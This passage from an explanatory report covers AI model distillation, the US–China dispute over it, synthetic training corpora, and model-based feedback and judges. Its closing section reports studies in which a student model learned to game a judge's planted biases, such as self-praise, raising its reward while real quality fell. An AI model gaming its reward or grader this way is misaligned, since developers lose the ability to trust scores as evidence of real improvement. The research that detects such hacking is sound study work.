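Only some of these exchanges produced answers for a student to imitate. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's written reasoning to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it also used Claude to help build its training software. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude judge answers and write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

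In February Anthropic said that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities from American models, and used this to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. In September it said its own research had found that distillation could bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It did not say how large the uplift was.

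On 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of running such campaigns. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the outputs, but a developer can collect a great deal of text that does little to improve its model.

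The advisory's claim that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 is also hard to accept as written. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year, so GPT-5 cannot have been used to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

### China's reply, and Inkling

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide (translated in The National Law Review, *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026). It also claimed that American companies have disclosed in their own research reports that they extensively distilled Chinese models (Global Times, *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance (AFP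 in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (AP in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

At least one clear example supports the counter-charge. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, the American company whose distillation experiments appear above, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports that Thinking Machines generated some of Inkling's synthetic data with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company started Inkling's fine-tuning with answers from Kimi and other models whose parameters are public, then spent most of the remaining computing on reinforcement learning. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas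 Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude without permission, but a student model learns from the text the same way in either case.

Inkling also shows that a model can outperform one that helped train it. When human judges compared web applications without knowing which model had built them, Inkling scored 1257 and Kimi K2.5 scored 1185, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much of Inkling's score is due to Kimi's answers. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on outputs from GPT-4o, some of what Inkling learned from a later Kimi model may have originally come from OpenAI.

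### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, converted Anthropic's February figures into a quantity that can be compared with a training set. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed that each exchange with Moonshot and MiniMax contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Together the two companies had 16.4 million exchanges:

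$$16.4\text{ million}\times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$16.4\text{ million}\times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion tokens}$$

Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 20 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He considers this enough to improve a model meaningfully.

The estimate is proportional to the length of an exchange, which is a guess. At 2,000 tokens each, the same exchanges would total 33 billion tokens. The estimate also counts every exchange as one the companies kept for training. If they kept one token in ten, which is plausible when a developer filters heavily, the range falls to between 16 and 41 billion tokens, or about one to two times Olmo 3's set. Lambert thinks most distillation works this way, with developers using a large amount of a strong model's output to refine a small amount of good data.

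The same assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange gives an implausible result for Alibaba's September figure. The 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times Olmo 3's set. The explanation may be that one training example can use many exchanges. A model working on a program sends a new request after each step, often with much of the earlier text attached. If an average coding job took 100 requests, Alibaba's total would be about 1.5 million jobs. That would still be a large collection, but not far above the million or so prompts that Lambert gives as the usual size of a fine-tuning set.

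A small number of exchanges can still matter. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. That is reasonable for a large general model, but 200,000 written answers were enough to make a difference to Li and colleagues' small student model. The September report also attributes 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to DeepSeek, about 80 times the earlier total.

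### What the student still has to learn for itself

Lambert's main objection, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is that another company's answers are useful near the beginning of training, when a developer fine-tunes a base model to start it reasoning in a certain way. The developer then generates and filters more examples and runs extensive reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the student has to make its own attempts, which take up most of the computing and can't be replaced by another model's answers. Lambert argues that as developers do more reinforcement learning, the early answers account for less of the final performance.

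Closed models also limit what a competitor can learn from them. Companies that sell access to a model generally don't reveal the token probabilities needed for the more efficient forms of distillation, so a rival has to train on the model's written answers or ask it for judgements. The strongest model is often not the best teacher for this kind of training, as the OpenThoughts developers found.

In reinforcement learning the student makes its own attempts, but a competitor's model can write the problems, build the tests or grade the results. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude for all three, and that Alibaba used it to develop reinforcement learning environments. Lambert doubts that this helps much, because grades from a model are messy and the strongest models cost too much to use at that scale. His argument about cost applies mainly to grading, because every attempt needs a new judgement,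 whereas developers can reuse a good problem with a working test for thousands of attempts.

The early answers may also matter more than their share of the training suggests. A student model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a problem it never solves, so a few thousand good examples could determine whether it starts learning at all. Lambert accepts that distillation is probably very useful when a developer enters a new field, and cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

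A company without access to those answers can start in other ways. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, although that base model's training data included some of OpenAI's answers from the web. A developer can also train a model on the best of the model's own attempts, or pay people to write answers. American laboratories spend heavily on such answers through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China also has plenty of experts. Using a competitor's model is cheaper and quicker, but on this view the companies could have reached the same capability without it.

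Lambert argues that a company that cannot buy enough chips can pay to generate data with another company's model, in effect renting the chips behind it. He thinks Chinese developers benefit from this but doubts it is crucial to the later stages of their training.

The two sides contradict each other over Kimi K3. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably arrived too late to affect K3. Anthropic also disabled Fable 5 worldwide for a time in June, after the Commerce Department restricted it. In its September report, Anthropic identified Zhipu as the company that tried to collect Fable 5's outputs, and said that Zhipu gave up. It also reported that most of the requests in a ten-day sample from Moonshot went to Opus, another Anthropic model. The agencies' claim could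 still be true, but supporting it would take training records or dated data.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further on the day of the advisory, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. That would follow if distillation were the only stage of training. As a counterexample, Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's smaller model, Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

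### The teacher's name in the student's answers

Some Chinese models answer that they are Claude when a user asks what they are. Lambert attributes this to next-token prediction. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers makes a model more likely to produce phrases that recur in them, including those in which the teacher names itself. He thinks the effect comes from data that includes the teacher's reasoning, and that final answers alone would probably not cause it.

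A model's use of the name Claude is evidence that its training data included text from Claude or text that imitates it. It is poor evidence of how much, because a short, frequent phrase is among the easiest things for a model to learn. It also doesn't show how the text got there, since chatbot answers are common on the web. Nor does it show how capable the model is, since a student can learn its teacher's style without its abilities, as Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT did. A developer can also remove the name from the data and keep the worked solutions.

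### Evidence that could settle it

Published Chinese research confirms the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for its November report. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a Qwen model. In a 2025 case, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for the company's smaller Qwen models. Opinions still differ on how much the leading models have gained from such data. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even Just Security, in arguing for sanctions,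 concedes that the gain is "difficult to measure from the outside".

A developer could directly measure its gain from a competitor's model with an ablation, which repeats the training without one ingredient. It would fine-tune one copy of a base model on the competitor's answers and another on answers from its own models or from paid experts. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take the same new tests. If the gap between them closed during reinforcement learning, the competitor's answers had mostly saved time, but if it remained, they had supplied something the developer could not easily replace. No such comparison seems to be public for the large models in dispute.

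The closest evidence is DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models, in which distillation beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin. But the student was small, and the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. Anthropic could add to this evidence by publishing the research behind its claim of "significant uplift". That research would show how much a student model can gain from a frontier model's outputs, but not how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

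Another test is to see what happens when a company loses access to a competitor's model. Its next model should fall behind, especially in the skills it had been collecting, if the competitor's outputs are the core of its development, but the delay should be short if they are mainly a starting point. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, but this shows only that MiniMax valued the newest teacher. A clean test would require a company to lose access to every teacher at once. The American agencies list 18 models from four companies that Moonshot learned from, and a Chinese developer that lost them all could still train on other Chinese companies' open models, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Kimi.

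## Training text written by models

A synthetic corpus is training text that a model or program writes. Distillation trains a student to behave like its teacher, but a synthetic corpus only has to be good training material, so the model that writes it need not be stronger than the student. The writer often works from a document that the student won't have when it answers questions. A small model can therefore turn an encyclopedia article into useful questions and answers, even if it couldn't have answered those questions without the article.

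Synthetic text is now a routine part of pretraining. SKT, a South Korean telecoms company, trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, books and synthetic data. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company generated the newest synthetic data with its own models and stronger open ones.

### One product page, rewritten twice

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, describes rewriting existing documents as the dominant way to make synthetic pretraining text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts used and sample outputs. One sample began as a shop's web page from Common Crawl for a Porsche 911 intercooler. The page repeats its title three times, includes stray menu text such as "More Views" and lists every model year from 1978 to 1989 separately.

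Kang and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite the page as a long, complete article in the style of Wikipedia, with the same content. The model wrote three paragraphs. It dropped the menu text, turned the years into a range and explained in full sentences that a larger cooler sends cooler air to the engine, which allows more power. It also added praise that wasn't on the page, calling the part "an ideal choice".

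In response to a second prompt, the model wrote nine question-and-answer pairs meant to cover everything on the page, and seven are sound. One of the other two has a question about the cooling area of the original part, but the answer, "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", describes the shop's cooler. The other is based on the shop's phrase "bolts in stock location", which means that the cooler fits where the original did. The model turned it into a question about where to install the bolts.

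A filter then removed documents that were under about 50 tokens or far too long. It checked only length, and both rewrites are long enough to pass despite their mistakes. The last step was to shuffle the surviving rewrites with ordinary web pages.

Moonshot used a more careful rewriting method for Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), a model rewrites a long document in short pieces, preserving the surrounding context, and software joins the results. Moonshot varies the prompts to get different styles and perspectives, and compares the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source.

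### Textbooks, expansions and instructions

A model that writes a textbook has much less source material to rely on. In Kang and colleagues' version, the model reads a web page and outlines a ten-chapter book for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, in about 450 tokens, often with exercises and answers. One outline, on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League, which was a baseball league, as one of the team's two main fields. Nothing in the later steps would correct this mistake, because the model no longer sees the original page.

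Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic textbooks famous. In 2023 the company trained Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on such text, and it matched the scores of much larger models. Hugging Face openly reproduced the method in its Cosmopedia project. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several universities, argues that both projects relied on a single template, which made the text too uniform. Microsoft returned selected web pages to the training data for later Phi models. Kang and colleagues report that Phi-4's developers credited synthetic text with improving reasoning but acknowledged that it increased the risk of invented facts.

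Another approach is to expand a small set of trusted documents into many related texts. EntiGraph, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, picks out the people, places and things in a document and has a model write about how they are related. PleIAs and its partners built a larger expansion called SYNTH, which turned about 80 million tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion. For each passage, one model writes 100 questions, with the type, difficulty, language, style and kind of user chosen at random. Software finds a similar passage elsewhere in the collection, and a second model uses both passages to write out its reasoning and an answer. In a fifth of the examples, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt, so that the student model doesn't learn that every question has a confident answer.

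Developers also use models to generate instructions with answers, mainly for fine-tuning. Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Self-Instruct, in 2022. A model uses a small set of example tasks as a pattern to write new instructions, adds any input they need and then writes the answers. This let developers teach a base model to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples.

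### How much the student gains

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured how well they predicted natural text they had not seen. Training on model-written rewrites of web pages alone was no faster than training on the raw pages. But a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Training on model-written textbooks alone gave notably worse results than training on web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not.

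In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and data budgets grew. For textbooks, it was often under 5% in the smaller runs. These figures are specific to unfiltered web pages. Part of a rewrite's advantage over the Porsche page comes from removing clutter, so a developer who already cleans the web text would gain less from rewriting it.

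DatologyAI reported that, on 14 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens scored 63.7% with BeyondWeb's rewrites and 56.6% with web text alone. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 57.4% with the rewrites and 50.7% without them. With the rewrites, the larger model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the final score of the web-only model. However, DatologyAI made the rewrites from a carefully selected web collection and compared them with a lightly curated one, so the quality of the source accounts for some of the difference. BeyondWeb's lead over Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, which also consists of rewrites of high-quality pages, was smaller, at 2.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

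PleIAs and its partners trained three 600-million-parameter models on different pretraining text. One was trained on SYNTH, one on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and one on slightly more than one pass through a collection of educational PDFs. The only other difference was that the Wikipedia and PDF models were briefly fine-tuned, because otherwise they could not produce valid multiple-choice answers. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

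Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found no advantage in purely synthetic text, perhaps because they measured how well models predict natural text. PleIAs measured how well models answer questions, and SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers. The two models that wrote SYNTH had also learned from a much stronger model. The PleIAs result is good evidence that training on this kind of corpus can make a small model better at answering questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the stronger model.

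A larger model does not always produce better training text, at least when it is rewriting existing pages. Kang and colleagues had Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages for a 1-billion-parameter student. The 8-billion model's text was better than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's was no better than the 8-billion model's and was worse for Wikipedia-style articles. DatologyAI found that text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model improved a student of the same size by 1.8 points. Among four larger models, OLMo-2-7B produced the best training text despite having the lowest general benchmark score.

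### Why a rewrite helps when it adds no facts

Rewriting might help because it makes text denser, because it puts the same facts into more useful formats, or because it lets a student meet them repeatedly without rereading the same words. DatologyAI ran a series of smaller experiments that help to separate these explanations. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. Half of this was usually good web text, and DatologyAI varied the other half:

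| The other 10 billion tokens | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5 |
| More web text from the same documents | 46.2 |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the web text | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia's textbooks and stories | 47.1 |
| Rewrites of lower-quality web text | 48.6 |
| Rewrites of the same web text | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb's full method | 50.4 |

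Rewriting the text added 3.7 points compared with training on the original twice, while replacing the second pass with new web text added only 0.7. Avoiding repetition therefore explains little of the gain here, although two passes is not much repetition.

Moonshot tested heavier repetition on an early version of Kimi K2, using a benchmark of short factual questions. The model scored 23.76% after ten passes over the original encyclopedia text, 27.39% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.94% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. Ten passes over a single rewrite repeat the same words, so the first 3.6 points of improvement must come from something other than varied wording. Only the last 1.6 points can be due to varying the words, and a difference that small could be partly chance.

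Density also explains only part of the gain. Summaries, which pack the same content into fewer words, added 1.2 points, but Kang and colleagues prompted for long articles instead, and those rewrites helped too.

To test the effect of format without rewriting, DatologyAI increased the share of natural conversations in ordinary web text. Raising it from 3.67% to 20% improved the score from 43.2% to 44.0%, and raising it to 50% added only another 0.1 points. The benefit of a single format also seems to level off. Students trained partly on question-and-answer rewrites improved early and then stopped improving much, while BeyondWeb's mixture of formats kept increasing its lead over web text. In the earlier experiment on biographies, varied versions also improved the answers.

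If the separate gains from fresh text, summaries and conversation were additive, they would total 2.8 points, less than the 3.7 from rewriting. The rewriting model may supply some of the difference by adding its own knowledge. The weak link between a model's test scores and the value of its text is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because even a weak model was trained on far more text than the 20 billion tokens used to train its student. This question matters for the later discussion of whether machine-made data can teach anything new.

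### A skill that improved and one that did not

*AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that look for gaps in a student model's abilities and write examples to fill them. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tested on IFEval and IFBench, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". In each round, the system fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, reviews its mistakes and looks for requirements with too few examples in the training pool. An agent then has a model write several times as many examples as needed and keeps those that pass a program's check, a separate review of their meaning and a check for overlap with the test questions.

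The best IFEval score was 81.6% in a run that could add new examples and 78.2% in one that could only select and edit existing ones. On IFBench the scores were 52.0% and 49.0%. Results for individual skills varied much more. One requirement, repeat_prompt, is to repeat the user's request word for word. Its pass rate stayed near 40% for eight rounds, rose to 75.6% when the system added a batch of examples in the ninth, and stayed between 62% and 80% afterwards. Another, odd_even_syllables, is to alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. The system supplied examples in three rounds, and the pass rate was zero each time.

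He and colleagues suggest that more examples can't teach a requirement the model cannot yet follow at all. The student could already repeat a request some of the time, so the examples may have taught it mainly when to do so. Alternating syllables also requires counting, and a model that processes text as tokens doesn't receive syllables directly. A finished sentence that meets the requirement doesn't show how the syllables were counted. Examples that included the count for each word would better test whether the student lacked the ability or the original examples taught it poorly.

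Varying the requests also worked better than repeating them in another of He and colleagues' experiments, where two systems tried to fix the same kind of mistake. One trained the student on more examples with the same wording, which mostly repeated a lesson that wasn't working, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The other varied the wording and order of the request, and accuracy rose by 34.8 points.

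### Errors, sameness and test questions

Synthetic text can teach mistakes. Two of the nine pairs from a single product page were wrong in ways a length filter would not catch, though one page is not enough to estimate the error rate of a whole corpus. Moonshot's comparison of meanings should catch rewrites that stray far from their source, but it could miss one bad answer in a long list. *Kimi K2* lists factual accuracy and invented content among the unsolved problems of using the method more widely, and Moonshot rewrote its other large collections at most twice.

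Some kinds of text, such as arithmetic, allow stronger checks. SYNTH's developers took about 3,000 arithmetic problem templates, changed the numbers and had a program recalculate the answers. By contrast, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), many of the pipelines behind its models leave the final answer unchecked and rely on varied tasks based on real material. The developers also report that their model improved when they used the newly released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write and carry out tasks. A strong model may therefore be more useful for solving tasks than for rewriting a page that already contains the facts.

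Sameness is harder to fix with a filter, since every document can be good on its own. SYNTH's developers found that a single large model kept producing similar questions even when they rotated its instructions, so they randomized the type, difficulty and style of each question. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web pages. The web pages were also closest to the test texts in their word frequencies, yet they did not produce the best models. In a single round of training, cleaner text can be worth some loss of variety, especially when most of the mixture is still natural. Repeated training on model outputs is different because it can lead to model collapse.

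Test questions can also leak into a synthetic corpus. A model that has memorised a benchmark might reproduce its questions in the text it writes, and a check for matching phrases, such as the one in AutoSFT, can miss reworded copies. Developers can also fit a corpus to a test without copying anything. AutoSFT chooses what to teach based on the student's failures on the same benchmarks that later measure its progress. SYNTH's developers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after interim tests exposed gaps. Both are sensible ways to teach, but they make the scores a less reliable guide to how the student will do on other tasks. A benchmark that the developers had not consulted while making the corpus would give a fairer measure.

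## Feedback from models compared with feedback from people

A teacher model can grade a student model's answers as well as write text for it to learn from. Grades are especially useful for tasks where no program can check the result, such as summarising a post or comforting a user. Developers first got these grades from people, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps most of the same steps, but a model gives the grades.

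### From a rater's choice to a reward

In RLHF, a fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, the rater, chooses the better one. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of these choices. They then train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

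$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. A gap of 1.1 in A's favour means a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, so if raters choose A three times out of four, the gap moves towards 1.1. A large gap shows that people agree about which answer is better, not that it is much better. A spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers could produce a larger gap than a serious difference that divides the raters.

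In the last stage, the student π writes answers y to requests x, and the reward model's scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the fine-tuned model that the student started from. The KL penalty, weighted by β, discourages the student from drifting towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which it may score wrongly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), optimizes the same objective by training the student directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

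In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out that even in RLHF the reward comes from a model, since no person reads the answers during reinforcement learning. In RLAIF, a model also takes over the earlier task of choosing between answers, following instructions that people write.

### Four ways to replace the rater

The simplest way to replace human raters is to ask a model which answer it prefers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed Google's PaLM 2 Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked it to discuss the summaries' quality. They then recorded the probabilities it gave to choosing "1" and "2". The order of the summaries could affect the result, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They trained a reward model on these averages, which preserved the judge's uncertainty, so that 0.6 against 0.4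 counted as a weaker preference than 0.95 against 0.05.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which the judge applies written principles (they used about ten). In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The developers then prompt it to identify what is wrong with its answer under one of the principles and to rewrite it. They repeat this several times with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model chooses which of two answers better satisfies a principle, and the developers train a reward model on these choices. Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

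A student model can also grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new request and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. With GPT-4 as the outside judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of its own feedback and 20.4% after two.

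A judge that doesn't improve eventually limits its student, because it can't tell a good answer from a better one. So in *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the judge alongside the student. To avoid relying on the judge's own ratings, they trained it on pairs of answers where they could assume which was better from how each was made. For example, they ranked an answer assembled from solutions to smaller questions above one written in a single attempt. Their models kept improving for at least ten rounds, while models trained with the comparison methods got worse after two. J-Zero uses no outside tasks, but its judge starts as an existing reward model, so the method still depends on preferences collected earlier.

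Finally, a developer can split the judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria written for one request. In Lambert's example, the request is for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the criteria include naming exactly five objects, choosing each from a different culture and period, and using engaging language. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and software adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing other warning signs and 2 for not guessing the cause. An answer that omits the warning signs but meets the other two criteria earns 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

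### What a judgement measures

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with a model's estimate of it. How much this matters depends on the goal. If a developer wants summaries that readers find useful, the readers' judgement is part of what the developer is trying to measure. A model's judgement is a prediction of it, and that prediction is wrong if readers consistently disagree.

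When an answer is either right or wrong, a person's judgement and a model's judgement are both proxies for correctness. A person has no special authority over whether a number is prime, for example, so the developer should use whichever judge makes fewer mistakes. Many tasks involve both correctness and preference, since a user may want an explanation that is correct and pleasant to read.

Even when the goal is to please people, a rater's judgement is only partly what developers want to measure. A paid rater who reads a hundred summaries in a day stands in for the real reader and follows the developer's guidelines. People also sometimes prefer flattery to advice they would later be glad to have received.

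| | Human raters | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per judgement | About $1 to $10 or more | Often under a cent; more for the strongest models |
| Consistency | Raters disagree with one another | Less random, but sensitive to the order of answers and the wording of the question |
| Expertise | From casual readers to specialists | Broad but uneven, and weaker in small models |
| Where errors come from | Haste, missing knowledge, personal taste, poor guidelines | Training data, prompts, and features that look like quality, such as length |
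| Errors shared with the student | Less directly, though people wrote much of its training text | Often likely, especially if the two models are related |
| Who sets the standard | The raters, within the developer's guidelines | Whoever writes the principles or rubric, and the people whose preferences trained the judge |

Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and model preferences as the reverse. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of judgements, but a consistent preference for long answers doesn't. Collecting more labels only reinforces that preference in the reward model.

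Lambert's contrast is only a rule of thumb. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had humans and models judge answers in two ways, by scoring each one separately and by choosing between them. For both groups, the scores and choices conflicted in 60% of comparisons. People can also share a bias. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which taught an earlier assistant to avoid controversial questions altogether.

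A developer can inspect a list of ten principles more easily than the combined effect of tens of thousands of private ratings. The list makes the standard clearer but not necessarily more representative. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc.

### The early comparisons

Lee and colleagues trained some small PaLM 2 students on human labels and others on labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model, then asked people to judge the outputs. For summaries, people preferred the student trained on AI labels to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked the two students about equally. On requests that might lead to harm, people rated as harmless 88% of answers from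 the student trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

The judge didn't need to be very accurate to improve the student. When Lee and colleagues used a judge the same size as the student for summaries, it agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time, but people preferred the trained student to the starting model 68% of the time. Having the judge score answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model, raised that preference rate to 74%. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

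Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a strong model is more useful for judging answers or for writing them. The usual method at the time was to fine-tune a student model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train it on GPT-4's preferences. They reproduced the large gains from the second step, often more than 10 percentage points in win rate. But when they skipped the feedback and fine-tuned students on GPT-4's answers instead, the results were as good or better for every base model they tried. Adding GPT-4's feedback after fine-tuning on its answers improved the students little or not at all.

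The test should have favoured feedback, because the model that supplied it also judged the final comparison. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the students' own attempts were too weak. A judge can only choose among the answers it receives, so if none is as good as GPT-4's own, imitating GPT-4 works better. This result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who compared human labels with AI labels and didn't test fine-tuning on the judge's answers.

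Lambert writes that AI feedback has since become the default in published work, although the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He cites 2025 studies in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the others to models. No study has yet established the right balance across all kinds of task.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

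A judge may give its own answers high marks because it is biased or because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a simple comparison of scores can't show which. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent "gold" judgement of the answer's quality from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answer 9 out of 10 and the gold score is also 9, it isn't showing favouritism, even if it gives other models much lower marks.

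The size of the bias varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared models' scores for their own answers with other judges' scores on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, though GPT-4o had relatively little. Judges can also favor other models from their own family. When Qwen models judged other Qwen models, nine of the twelve pairings showed a positive bias.

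A student model may share its judge's mistakes. If both have learned the same false statement, the judge will reward the student for repeating it during training. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but that judge isn't fully independent, because companies train their models on much of the same web text.

### Students that exploit their graders

A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor source of reward, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Reward models trained on human choices have the same weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which training a student too hard to score well on one reward model lowered its score on a more trusted one.

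In real training it is hard to tell whether a rising score is due to better answers or to reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the original score separately. In six of eight settings the student, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the original score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the student scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

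Student models began to exploit a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following experiments, the student began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was much less common.

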